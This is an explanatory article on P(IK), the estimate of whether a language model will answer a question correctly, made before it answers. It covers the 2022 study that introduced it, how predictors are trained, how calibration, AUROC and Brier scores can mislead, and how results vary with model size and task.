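# P(IK): predicting whether a language model knows an answer before it answers, and how this changes with model size

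## What it means to predict an answer before giving it

P(IK), short for "the probability that I know", is an estimate of how likely a language model is to answer a question correctly, made from the question alone before the model answers. A language model is a program that extends a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the term P(IK) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Here, a model "knows" an answer to the extent that it produces the right one when asked. The estimate comes from a predictor, which can be an extra output added to the model, a separate classifier that uses the model's internal numbers, or the model's own words.

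An illustration by Kadavath and colleagues lists five answers to the question "Who was the third president of the United States?": James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again, and George Washington. Jefferson is right, so two of the five are correct. P(IK) is the probability that the model will answer correctly, judged from the question alone. If these five answers are typical, a good estimate is about 0.4. P(True) is the probability that a particular answer, already given, is correct. A good estimate is near 0 for Monroe and near 1 for Jefferson.

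*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) writes the early estimate as P(correct | question) and the late one as P(correct | question, reasoning, answer). The ideal early estimate, P(IK), is the average of the ideal late estimates, P(True), for all possible answers, weighted by how often the model gives each answer. In the presidents example, that is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4.

### Why anyone would want the earlier estimate

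P(True) has more information to draw on, but P(IK) is available before the model answers, when the system can still do something else. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, list the options: the system can consult outside documents, spend longer reasoning, hand the question to a larger and more expensive model, or decline to answer. It could also pass the question to a person. Choosing any of these before answering saves the computation needed to generate a long answer that would then be discarded.

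The time saved by predicting before answering depends on the length of the answer. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured the difference for Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. They trained a small network to read the model's hidden states, which are the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer for each token. On five sets of competition-style mathematics problems, a score based on the last token of the prompt was ready in 25 to 44 milliseconds. A score based on the finished solution took between 58 and 230 seconds on average, nearly all of it spent writing the solution. They timed only eight problems per set, but that is enough to show a difference of three to four orders of magnitude.

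The drawback is that P(IK) gives every answer to the same question the same score, so it can't rank Jefferson above Monroe. P(True) is the right tool when a system has already drawn five answers and needs to show the user the best one.

P(IK) concerns well-posed questions, which a particular model may or may not answer correctly. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) separates these from questions that nobody could answer as posed, such as "When did the war end?" with no war specified. A model may also need to refuse questions of the second kind. A low P(IK) score on one may still be useful, but it does not show that the problem is the question rather than the model's knowledge.

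### What counts as being right about this

Checking a predictor requires something to compare it with, but a model does not always give the same answer. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls the draw. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that at temperature 1 the draw follows the model's own probabilities, while near temperature 0 (called greedy decoding) the software always picks the most likely token, so the answer stops varying.

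The success rate of a question is the fraction of a model's sampled answers to it that are correct. Kadavath and colleagues estimated it from 30 answers per question at temperature 1 and called it "ground truth P(IK)". This name makes it easy to confuse the prediction with the success rate being predicted. For example, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses plain "P(IK)" for a success rate measured from 20 samples, with no prediction involved.

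A model's success rate on a question is a workable measure of whether it knows the answer, but it can mislead. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with a counterexample in which a model is asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. About three quarters of the integers in that range are composite, so a model that picks at random succeeds about 75% of the time even if it knows nothing about factors.

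Given the outcomes, there are several ways to grade the predictor, and they reward different things.

A predictor has good calibration if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, the model should correctly answer about 70% of the questions the predictor scores at 0.7. Calibration error measures the mismatch. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins, takes the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the actual frequency of success, and averages the gaps. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. Finlay and colleagues point out that a predictor that outputs the model's overall accuracy for every question looks well calibrated but can't separate the questions the model will get right from those it will get wrong.

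AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a predictor's scores separate successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged but ruins the calibration.

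The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. Bad calibration and bad ranking both raise the score, and a predictor that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.25.

Ni and colleagues found that a score based on the prompt alone did worse on these measures than one based on the finished solution. Its AUROC was 0.785 against 0.884 on mathematics, and 0.650 against 0.725 on questions of fact, where its calibration error was much higher (0.268 against 0.104). The researchers also trained the two versions differently, so the missing answer may not account for the whole gap. But some gap would remain even if the early predictor were perfect.

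### A perfect predictor with a mediocre score

Suppose a test has 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. The model's success rate is 0.9 on each easy question and 0.4 on each hard one. A flawless predictor would output the matching rate for each question, and no predictor that sees only the question could do better.

If we draw one answer per question and grade the predictor on those answers, the model typically gets 90 easy questions right and 10 wrong, and 40 hard questions right and 60 wrong. Calibration is perfect. The AUROC compares each of the 130 successes with each of the 70 failures, which makes 9,100 pairs. The success has the higher score in 90 × 60 = 5,400 pairs, and the failure does in 40 × 10 = 400. The other 3,300 pairs are ties and count half, so the AUROC is (5,400 + 1,650) / 9,100, or about 0.775. The Brier score is 0.09 on the easy questions and 0.24 on the hard ones, which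 averages to 0.165. The predictor has no room to improve on either figure, because the whole shortfall from a perfect score comes from chance in which answers were drawn.

Alternatively, one can turn each success rate into a yes-or-no label, where the model "knows" the answer if its success rate is above 0.5. Every easy question becomes a yes and every hard one a no. The same predictions now rank every yes above every no, so the predictor's AUROC is 1. Its Brier score falls to 0.085, the average of 0.1² and 0.4². But its calibration now looks poor, because the share of yeses is 0% among the questions it scores at 0.4 and 100% among those it scores at 0.9.

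For contrast, one worse predictor outputs the overall average, 0.65, for every question, and another outputs 1 for easy questions and 0 for hard ones.

| Output on easy / hard questions | AUROC, single answers | Calibration error, single answers | Brier, single answers | AUROC, labels cut at 0.5 | Calibration error, labels cut at 0.5 | Brier, labels cut at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.4 | 0.775 | 0 | 0.165 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.085 |
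| 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.228 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.273 |
| 1 / 0 | 0.775 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the cut labels, the bottom predictor gets a perfect score, even though it assigns a probability of 0 to questions that the model answers correctly 40% of the time. When it is graded on single answers instead, its Brier score is no better than that of a predictor that always outputs 0.5. So the choice of label can change which predictor looks best.

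Medical statistics has the same problem. In *Risk prediction for individual patients*, van Dalen (2026) simulated 100,000 people with a risk score that was exactly right by construction. The AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.93, depending only on how the risks were spread across the population. When van Dalen made the outcome follow a fixed threshold on the score, the AUROC rose to 1 but the calibration plots showed poor calibration.

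This matters when reading the literature on P(IK), because papers use different labels. Kadavath and colleagues cut success rates at 0.5 for their main table of AUROC and Brier scores, and sometimes at 0.25 for a set of mathematics problems on which few success rates exceeded 0.5. Real labels made with a cutoff are noisier than those in the example. With 30 samples, about one in ten questions with a true success rate of 0.4 will land above 0.5 by chance. Ni and colleagues graded their scores on individual sampled answers, and Chen and colleagues ask whether the single greedy answer is correct. For the question about the third president, if the five answers above reflected the model's true probabilities, "Thomas" would be the most likely first word and the greedy answer would be Jefferson. The greedy label would then be "knows", but a cutoff of 0.5 would label the same question "does not know"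 for the same model, because its success rate is 0.4.

An AUROC of 0.86 in one study and 0.78 in another does not show that the first predictor is better unless both studies used the same kind of label on similar questions.

Comparing small and large models also requires care, even when the label stays fixed, because the models differ in accuracy. If a small model gets 5% of a test right, a predictor that outputs 0.05 every time has a Brier score of about 0.05, which looks very good. Kadavath and colleagues saw this effect in their P(True) results. Small models failed nearly everything on some tasks, so predictions near zero were enough for a very low score. If the Brier score gets worse as models grow, the reason may only be that the larger models' successes are harder to predict.

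### Knowing oneself, or knowing the question

Kadavath and colleagues did the 2022 work because they eventually wanted to train honest AI systems that report their confidence accurately. They reasoned that a system must first be able to recognise what it does and does not know. P(True) measures this only indirectly, because it concerns whether a proposed answer is correct, and Jefferson was the third president whichever model proposed his name. P(IK) was meant to capture whether a given model will come up with "Jefferson" itself.

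A model trained to give P(IK) may be picking up something about what it has stored and can retrieve, but Kadavath and colleagues concede in a footnote that it could instead be learning "how hard is this question in general?" In that case, it has learned that questions about presidents tend to be answered correctly and questions about minor rodeo museums tend not to be, which an outsider with no access to the model could learn too.

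None of the scores above can settle this on its own. In the worked example, suppose the easy questions are all about famous people and the hard ones all about obscure people. A predictor that only recognises fame can then output 0.9 for the easy questions and 0.4 for the hard ones, and score as well as a perfect predictor. One way to separate the two readings is to find cases where they predict different results, such as a question that one model gets right and a comparable model gets wrong. Another is to keep the problem fixed and change the material supplied with it, as *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) does, to see whether confidence changes with the evidence that decides success.

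How much the distinction matters depends on the use. A predictor that only estimates a question's difficulty may be good enough for deciding when to run a search, at least while the questions resemble those it was trained on. It isn't enough for the honesty project, because a model can fail on an easy question or succeed on a hard one, and those are the cases where self-knowledge would improve the prediction.

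## How a P(IK) predictor is trained

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained the predictor on questions paired with a record of how the model had done on each one. The predictor could learn anything in the question that helped to predict that record, and nothing in the training procedure pushed it to rely on the model's own knowledge rather than the question's general difficulty. What P(IK) means in practice therefore depends a lot on how they made the record.

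The experiments used four Anthropic language models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models had been trained to continue text but not to act as chat assistants. The questions came from TriviaQA, a large public trivia dataset with reference answers. Its size helps when a new part of the model has to be trained from scratch.

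### From one question to thirty labels

One TriviaQA question asks where the intercostal muscles are, and the reference answer is "between the ribs". To test a model on a question like this, Kadavath and colleagues first showed it ten other randomly chosen trivia questions with their answers, then the question itself and the word "Answer:". Without the examples, a model that only continues text might write another question or a paragraph about anatomy. After ten examples, it almost always writes a short answer in the same style, which matters because the grading compares strings.

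The model then wrote 30 answers at temperature 1, and a program marked each one right or wrong. If 20 were right, the training set would get 30 copies of the same text, including the ten examples, with 20 copies labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". Kadavath and colleagues describe the copying as a convenient way to approximate a "soft" label (here, the fraction 2/3) with many "hard" ones (yes or no).

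The same procedure works for other tasks with a different prompt and grader. For Python functions, the prompt was the beginning of a source file, with no solved examples, and an answer counted as correct if it passed the function's tests.

### The value head

A language model normally outputs a probability for every possible next token. Kadavath and colleagues added a value head, a small extra output layer that produces a single number. In its simplest form, a value head multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a logit, z. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the logit into a probability, so a logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 and a logit of 0.69 gives about 2/3.

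A new head's outputs are meaningless until it is trained, whatever the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues trained the head together with the whole model beneath it, which is called fine-tuning. This gives the predictor more freedom than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the hidden states of an unchanged model. It also means that a fine-tuned copy of the model predicts how well the original, which generated the 30 answers, would do.

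The head produces a score at every token. For both training and the final score, the researchers used only the one at the last token of the input, just before the model would begin its answer. For a few questions, they also plotted the scores at earlier tokens to show how the estimate changed through the question, though the head was not trained on unfinished questions.

### Why yes-or-no labels produce a probability

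The training minimises cross-entropy loss, which penalises the predictor according to how little probability it gave to the label that came up. If the output is c, each "I know" copy costs −ln c and each "I don't know" copy costs −ln(1 − c). With 20 copies of one and 10 of the other, the average cost is

L(c) = −(2/3) ln c − (1/3) ln(1 − c).

The slope of this curve is −(2/3)/c + (1/3)/(1 − c), which is zero when c = 2/3. The loss there is 0.637, compared with 0.693 at c = 0.5 and 0.838 at c = 0.9. The loss can't reach zero because no single output fits both kinds of copy, so the predictor does best by outputting the fraction of correct answers.

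That fraction is only an estimate of the true success rate. If the true rate is p, the standard error from n samples is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.09 for p = 2/3 and n = 30. A question with 20 correct answers out of 30 could easily have a true success rate of 0.6 or 0.75. These errors average out to zero, so they tend to cancel across similar questions when the predictor has to fit a great many at once, though a predictor that memorised its training questions would memorise the errors too. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* states the general result that the expected loss is lowest at the true success rate, because the sampled fraction is right on average and the loss is linear in the label.

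The same work, which used only ten answers per training example, found that this noise would give even a perfect predictor a Brier score of 0.003 to 0.008 against the sampled success rates, depending on the dataset. The trained predictors scored between 0.092 and 0.111 on average. Most of their error therefore had some other cause, and drawing more answers for the test would have changed their scores very little.

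### Why the batches were so large

Each training step averages the corrections from a batch of examples. Kadavath and colleagues used batches of 7,680 examples and a learning rate (the size of each step) one third of that used in pretraining. They report that using a larger batch than normal was important because the labels were noisy.

A larger batch makes the average correction less noisy. With cross-entropy, each copy pushes the logit by an amount proportional to the gap between its label (1 or 0) and the output. Suppose a question has 20 "I know" copies and 10 "I don't know" copies, and the output is already correct at 2/3. Each "I know" copy still pushes the logit up by 1/3, and each "I don't know" copy pushes it down by 2/3. These pushes cancel over all 30 copies, since 20 × 1/3 = 10 × 2/3, but a small batch may contain too many copies of one kind. If every copy in the batch came from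 a question with this success rate, the average push would have a standard deviation of 0.08 in a batch of 32 and 0.005 in a batch of 7,680.

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) found the same effect in image classification. When many training labels were wrong, larger batches gave better results because the misleading signals roughly cancelled, leaving a small useful one. Each P(IK) label correctly records the result of one attempt, but contradictory labels for the same input affect a training step in much the same way as wrong ones.

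Some predictors of this kind don't need very large batches. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* uses the sampled fraction directly in the loss, so each example already averages ten attempts, and it trains with batches of eight. It also freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

### Asking for a percentage instead

Kadavath and colleagues also tried a version with no value head. They trained the model to answer the question "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, up to 100%. They hoped that a few solved examples in the prompt would help this version greatly on new kinds of questions. They saw no major gains in early experiments, so they continued with the value head, which also has the advantage of being readable at any token.

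This is only weak evidence against training a model to state its confidence, and "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" describes the idea as worth returning to. Other researchers have since trained models to do this in words or numbers.

*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* uses a method between the two. The prompt asks whether the available information is enough to answer correctly and offers two letters, one for answering now and one for seeking more information. The predictor's output is the probability of the first letter relative to the second, and training adjusts that probability directly. This avoids an ambiguity in stated percentages. If a model writes "80%" but assigned only a 30% probability to writing that figure, it isn't clear which number to trust.

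### What the label misses

The label records whether answers were correct, and a model can be correct without knowing much. In Evans's example, a model is asked for a composite integer from 1 to 100. If it picks an integer in that range at random, it would get about 22 "I know" labels out of 30, and a well-trained predictor should output about 0.74. The same problem affects any question with few plausible answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) avoided it by asking about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are hard to guess and have a single clear answer.

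Their main finding was the opposite case, in which a model has information it fails to produce. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three open models with seven to nine billion parameters, and trained a linear probe on the hidden states to score question-and-answer pairs. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, but the model never wrote that answer in 1,000 attempts. The 2022 procedure would label such a question "I don't know" all 30 times.

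Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found that a milder version of this is common. They supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model finish. In 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. The first token gives away part of the answer, so some of these corrections may be informed guesses. But the models also continued a correct opening more confidently than a wrong opening of the same type that had seemed equally likely beforehand. This is hard to explain if they had no relevant knowledge.

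The gap has not closed in stronger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95–98% of the facts tested but fail to recall 26–34% of them when they answer directly. When the models reason before answering, the failure rate falls to 11–12%. A model's success rate therefore depends on how it answers, and a predictor trained on direct answers will probably underestimate that rate if the model is later given time to reason.

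The label is still useful for deciding whether to run a search, because that decision depends on the answer the model will actually give. But it can misstate what the model knows, because it counts a correct guess as "I know" and a failure of recall as "I don't know."

### Errors in the grading

A more ordinary problem is that the grader makes mistakes. A model that places the intercostal muscles "between adjacent ribs" is right, but a string comparison may reject its answer if that wording is not on the list of accepted answers. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) compared automatic grading with human judgements on five sets of questions, including TriviaQA. Even lenient string matching, which accepts a response if a reference answer appears anywhere in it, severely underestimated the models' accuracy, although the matches it found were usually right.

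Grading mistakes differ from sampling noise because they mostly go in one direction. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, but the grader rejects one in five of its correct answers. The measured success rate will be about 0.72, and drawing more answers won't correct it. The loss is then lowest when the predictor outputs 0.72, so the predictor learns to estimate how often the grader will accept the model's answers.

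The ten-example prompt probably reduced grading errors in 2022 by encouraging short answers, which string matching grades more accurately. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* gives a rough idea of the difference. On TriviaQA, exact string matching agreed with GPT-4o's grading on 93.2% of first answers, which were typically one to three tokens long, and on 83.8% of second answers, which were often longer and more discursive.

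A language model used in place of string comparison can still mislabel answers. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic graders' labels with human labels for 900 answers. When graders were told to reject anything the reference answer did not support, they tended to reject correct answers that added a true detail. Asking them instead whether the answer was factually correct brought their labels closer to the human ones for most combinations of grader and answering model.

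Grading errors can also distort the test of a predictor. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that random grading errors only make AUROC noisier, while errors that correlate with the predictor's scores can change which method appears best. A trained P(IK) predictor's scores can correlate with grading errors because the same grader usually supplies both its training labels and its test labels. For example, the predictor can learn to give lower scores to questions whose answers can be worded in many ways, and get a better test result because the grader marks some correct answers to those questions as wrong.

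### Whether an untrained model would do

Sampling 30 answers per question and fine-tuning a model with up to 52 billion parameters takes a lot of compute. In an appendix, Kadavath and colleagues tested three signals that require no training.

The simplest signal was the model's loss on its own answer at temperature 0, which measures how improbable the model found the tokens it wrote. The loss was averaged over the tokens rather than summed because harder programming problems need longer solutions, so a sum would partly measure length. The average loss partly separated successes from failures on both TriviaQA and HumanEval, a set of Python problems graded by running tests.

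The second signal was the entropy of the answer distribution. The idea was that a model that knows the answer will keep giving it, while a model that doesn't will make up something different each time. They drew 200 answers per question and estimated

H(A|Q) = average of −ln P(A|Q),

where P(A|Q) is the probability of writing answer A to question Q, token by token. On TriviaQA this worked as they expected, with lower entropy on the questions that the model got right.

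On HumanEval, however, the AUROC of entropy fell as the models grew. Larger models solved harder problems, but they often wrote many different correct programs, which raised their entropy over token sequences. For example, a model that writes eight correct programs with equal probability has an entropy of ln 8, or 2.08, while a model that alternates between two wrong programs has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. The second model's lower entropy wrongly suggests that it is the one that knows the answer.

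The label may have made this worse. For this test, a HumanEval problem counted as known if the chance of at least one success in ten attempts was above 0.5. That requires a success rate of only about 7%, so most of a model's programs for a known problem could be wrong. But the explanation that correct programs vary holds at any cutoff, and it led Kadavath and colleagues to conclude that entropy is not a robust measure of knowledge, especially for larger models.

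The third signal was how well the model predicted 30 sampled answers joined into one long text. Repetitive answers are easier to predict, so this is another measure of variety. This signal also got worse on HumanEval as model size increased.

All three untrained signals require the model to write at least one answer first, and entropy required 200 answers. The trained predictor needs its 30 answers only during training. The untrained signals also aren't probabilities of success, so a user would still need graded examples to convert them into probabilities.

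The entropy of the model's probabilities for the first answer token alone is an untrained signal that takes less compute and is available as soon as the model has processed the question. Sok and colleagues found that, in their 16 models, it predicted whether the greedy answer was correct with an AUROC between about 0.6 and 0.85 on English trivia and search questions. This makes it a strong baseline for any trained predictor on short factual answers.

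*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* compares predictions from the same two letter probabilities before and after training, measured against the same success rates. Training cut the Brier score by 20–60% and raised AUROC by up to 0.16. Some of that gain came from correcting the scale. When Kimi K2.6 chose among four diagnoses for emergency patients, its untrained predictions had a Brier score of 0.219. Rescaling them with two fitted parameters lowered this to 0.124, and full training lowered it to 0.105. Rescaling can't change the order of the questions, so AUROC stayed at 0.686, while full training raised it to 0.844.

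## Fine-tuned predictors: model size and transfer to new tasks

Kadavath and colleagues gave all four of their models, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the same P(IK) training on TriviaQA. They then tested the models' predictions on new trivia questions and on tasks unrelated to trivia. Larger models generally did better on both. This is the main evidence that P(IK) prediction improves with size, and it all comes from one family of models.

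On new trivia questions, the largest models were very well calibrated, while the smallest had higher calibration error. The 52-billion-parameter predictor also ranked questions well, with an AUROC of 0.864.

On TriviaQA, the small models looked worse calibrated than the large ones. This isn't a side effect of small models failing at everything, because that would have made their calibration look better.

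### Moving from trivia to other tasks

A test is out of distribution if it uses a kind of question the predictor never saw in training. Kadavath and colleagues used several such tests for predictors trained only on trivia. Their program-generated arithmetic problems range from "What is 4 plus 9?" to calculations like 622 × 363 − 596. In LAMBADA, the model must supply the missing last word of a story passage. In the Python problems, it must write functions that pass the problems' tests. GSM8K consists of school math word problems, which the model solves by writing out its reasoning before the final answer.

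The AUROC of the trivia-trained predictors generally rose with model size on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python. GSM8K was so hard for these models that the researchers tested only the largest one on it.

They also trained predictors on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python together. The table compares the two kinds of training for the 52-billion-parameter model. Both scores use labels made by thresholding success rates at 0.5.

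| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia only | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

For the predictor trained on four tasks, only GSM8K is out of distribution. Its other results show how well a predictor can do on tasks it was trained on. The gap between the two predictors is large for everything except trivia. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained predictor was not much better than guessing, although the model's successes there were quite predictable.

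### Ranking can transfer when the probabilities don't

Arithmetic is unusual in that the trivia-trained predictor ranked arithmetic problems better than it ranked trivia questions, but had a worse Brier score on arithmetic.

For example, suppose a model knows half the problems in a test, and a predictor outputs 0.3 for every problem the model knows and 0.05 for every problem it doesn't. The ranking is perfect, so the AUROC is 1. The Brier score is (0.7² + 0.05²) / 2, or about 0.246, which is hardly better than the 0.25 for always outputting 0.5. If we replace 0.3 with 1 and 0.05 with 0, the Brier score falls to zero, although this adds no information about any problem. The real arithmetic predictor partly had this problem, since its scores ranked problems well but were poorly calibrated. Training on arithmetic raised its AUROC slightly, from 0.928 to 0.987, and cut its Brier score by more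 than three quarters.

The high AUROC on arithmetic is also weak evidence of self-knowledge. A predictor that used only the operation and the length of the numbers would rank these problems well, since multiplying three-digit numbers is harder than adding single digits.

On LAMBADA, the trained predictor did poorly at both calibration and ranking. Its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always outputting 0.5. Kadavath and colleagues attribute the poor calibration to scores that were low for every passage. For example, a predictor that gave every passage 0.2 would get a Brier score of about 0.43 if the model knew 65% of the answers. Rescaling could have corrected the average score, but the AUROC was only 0.606, so the scores would still have done little to separate the answers the model knew from those it didn't.

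One possible reason is that LAMBADA hardly tests stored facts. In one of the paper's examples, the missing word is the name of a caller whom the passage has already introduced. Trivia training would not have taught the predictor to recognise when the last word can be worked out from the passage.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, also found that a predictor's ranking transferred to a new task better than its probabilities did. Their predictor sees the answer as well as the question, so it estimates P(True) rather than P(IK). They trained it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and tested it on TriviaQA. Its AUROC was 0.896, compared with 0.895 for a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the TriviaQA-trained predictor. Rescaling its outputs with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced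 the error to 0.031. When the ranking transfers to a new task, a few hundred graded questions may therefore be enough to correct the probabilities.

### Too low on new tasks, then too high

On new tasks, the trivia-trained predictors were mostly underconfident, so the model succeeded more often than they predicted. Kadavath and colleagues report this without explaining it. My best guess is that the predictors rely on familiarity. If odd wording and obscure subjects are associated with wrong answers in trivia, a predictor that has learned this will give a low score to anything that doesn't look like an ordinary trivia question, including a sum the model can do easily.

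On GSM8K, the predictor trained on four tasks was better calibrated than the trivia-trained one, but it was overconfident rather than underconfident. Training on plain arithmetic may have caused this by teaching the predictor that the model often gets short sums right. GSM8K problems contain similar numbers, but the model has to get several steps right in a row. The ranking also improved, from 0.624 to 0.752.

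If a system runs a search whenever the predictor's score is low, an underconfident predictor causes unnecessary searches, while an overconfident one lets the system give wrong answers without searching.

The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.121 on GSM8K and 0.145 on trivia. Kadavath and colleagues warn that the GSM8K score is misleading, because the model gets most of the problems wrong and low scores on those failures dominate the average. If 10% of the problems counted as known, a predictor that always output 0 would score 0.10.

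A more recent example shows how easy it is to get a low Brier score on a hard test. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, for its chance of answering each question, and compared its replies with success rates from 100 sampled answers. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the Brier score was 0.274. A fitted rescaling cut it to 0.014, almost equal to the 0.013 of a linear probe. This kind of rescaling can't rank the questions better, so the gain came from lowering the model's probability estimates. On the easier TriviaQA, the same rescaling only cut the score from 0.272 to 0.184, and the probe did much better at 0.110.

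### What the predictor may be carrying over

Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what a fine-tuned predictor learns that still works on unfamiliar questions, using a close relative of the 2022 method. They fine-tuned ten open models, the smallest with three billion parameters, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. In this format, a model's success rate is the probability it assigns to the correct option, so no sampling is needed. The test questions came from topics absent from training.

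The researchers compared each prediction with the model's accuracy and its consistency, which measures how strongly the model concentrates its probability on one option. For a question with M options, consistency is 1 − H / ln M, where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the options. Consistency ranges from 0, when all options are equally likely, to 1, when the model always picks the same one.

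A model can be highly consistent but inaccurate if it reliably chooses the wrong answer. If it assigns 97% probability to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is about 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is correct and 0.01 if it isn't.

On medical exam questions, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The predictor gave high scores to many questions on which the model kept choosing the same wrong option. On calculation problems, where the test topics were much closer to the training topics, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. Yax and colleagues found that predictors learned to track consistency early in training, and that this ability carried over to other datasets. The predictors learned to track accuracy later, and only for questions like those in the training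 set.

This could explain part of the transfer reported in 2022. A predictor that tracks consistency will rank questions well on any task where the model is usually right when it is consistent. But it will miss confident mistakes, the errors users most need to know about.

The Python results suggest that the trivia-trained predictors learned more than how varied the model's exact wording would be. On HumanEval, entropy became a worse guide to success as the models grew, because their correct programs varied more. If the predictors had carried over only a sense of how varied the wording would be, their AUROC on Python should have fallen with size too, but it generally rose. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two sets of Python problems were different.

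### How much weight the size trend can bear

The four models in the 2022 comparison shared a design and were each trained on 850 billion tokens, so differences between them are easier to attribute to size than differences between models from separate companies. But four models are few for a 65-fold range of sizes, and Kadavath and colleagues plotted the trends without fitting a scaling law. Their results don't show whether the improvement would continue or how much a further tenfold increase in size would help. The researchers describe their observations on trends and generalization as "limited in power and scope".

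Another difficulty is that the larger model knows more answers, so its predictor must label a different set of questions "known" than the smaller model's predictor does.

Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, and a predictor gives the easy ones a high score and all the others the same low score. If a small model answers only the easy questions correctly, the AUROC is 1. If a larger model also answers the medium ones correctly, the AUROC falls to 0.75, because medium and hard questions have the same score. If the predictor instead gives the hard questions a low score and all the others the same high score, the AUROC rises from 0.75 for the small model to 1 for the large one. In both cases the AUROC changes with model size, although the predictor's ability to tell questions apart stays the same.

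Brier scores have a similar problem. If a question has success rate p and the predictor outputs s, the expected squared error on a single answer is

(s − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first part is the predictor's error. The second depends only on the model that answers, and no predictor can reduce it. Yang and colleagues prove the general version of this result, and the average of p(1 − p) for each of their tests can be calculated from their published baselines. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, it is about 0.02 on SimpleQA, 0.12 on GPQA (a graduate-level science exam), and 0.02 on GSM8K, which is now easy for models of this size. As a model improves from nearly always failing a test to nearly always passing it, its success on single answers is hardest to predict in the middle stage. The 2022 table uses labels set by a cutoff, so the formula doesn't apply to it exactly, but questions with success rates near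 the cutoff are similarly hard to predict.

Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the entire model, so the predictor grew along with the model it was predicting, which is the hardest problem to fix after the experiment. A larger predictor could have done better because the original model already represented more about its own knowledge, because a larger network learns more from the same labels (including which kinds of question are generally hard), or both.

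Results from Xiao and colleagues suggest that the quality of the predictor matters a good deal by itself. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to predict its own successes on MMLU from the question alone, and got an AUROC of 0.719. When they instead trained the newer Qwen3-8B to predict Qwen2.5-7B's successes, the AUROC rose to 0.751. Both predictors had the same target model, so the gain came from changing the predictor.

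### Whether anyone has repeated it

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the 2022 experiment, which fine-tuned question-only predictors across several sizes of one model family and tested them on new tasks. Later work has mostly used P(IK) as a baseline. For example, *Mind the Generation Process* includes it in a comparison on three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, but these come from different generations or families, so the comparison can't show a size trend.

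*Mind the Generation Process* (2025) used six datasets, including TriviaQA and GSM8K, so it could have tested for an effect of model size with a different choice of models.

The nearest thing to a repeat is the set of MMLU predictors from Xiao and colleagues, who wanted to know whether models predict themselves better than they predict each other. They fine-tuned small and large models from two families by training a small set of added weights on about 10,000 questions. A predictor's score was its probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the named model would respond correctly. These are the results for models predicting themselves, with a range where the paper reports more than one figure:

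| Model | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.719–0.730 | 0.016–0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.029 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.728 | 0.016–0.022 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.028 |

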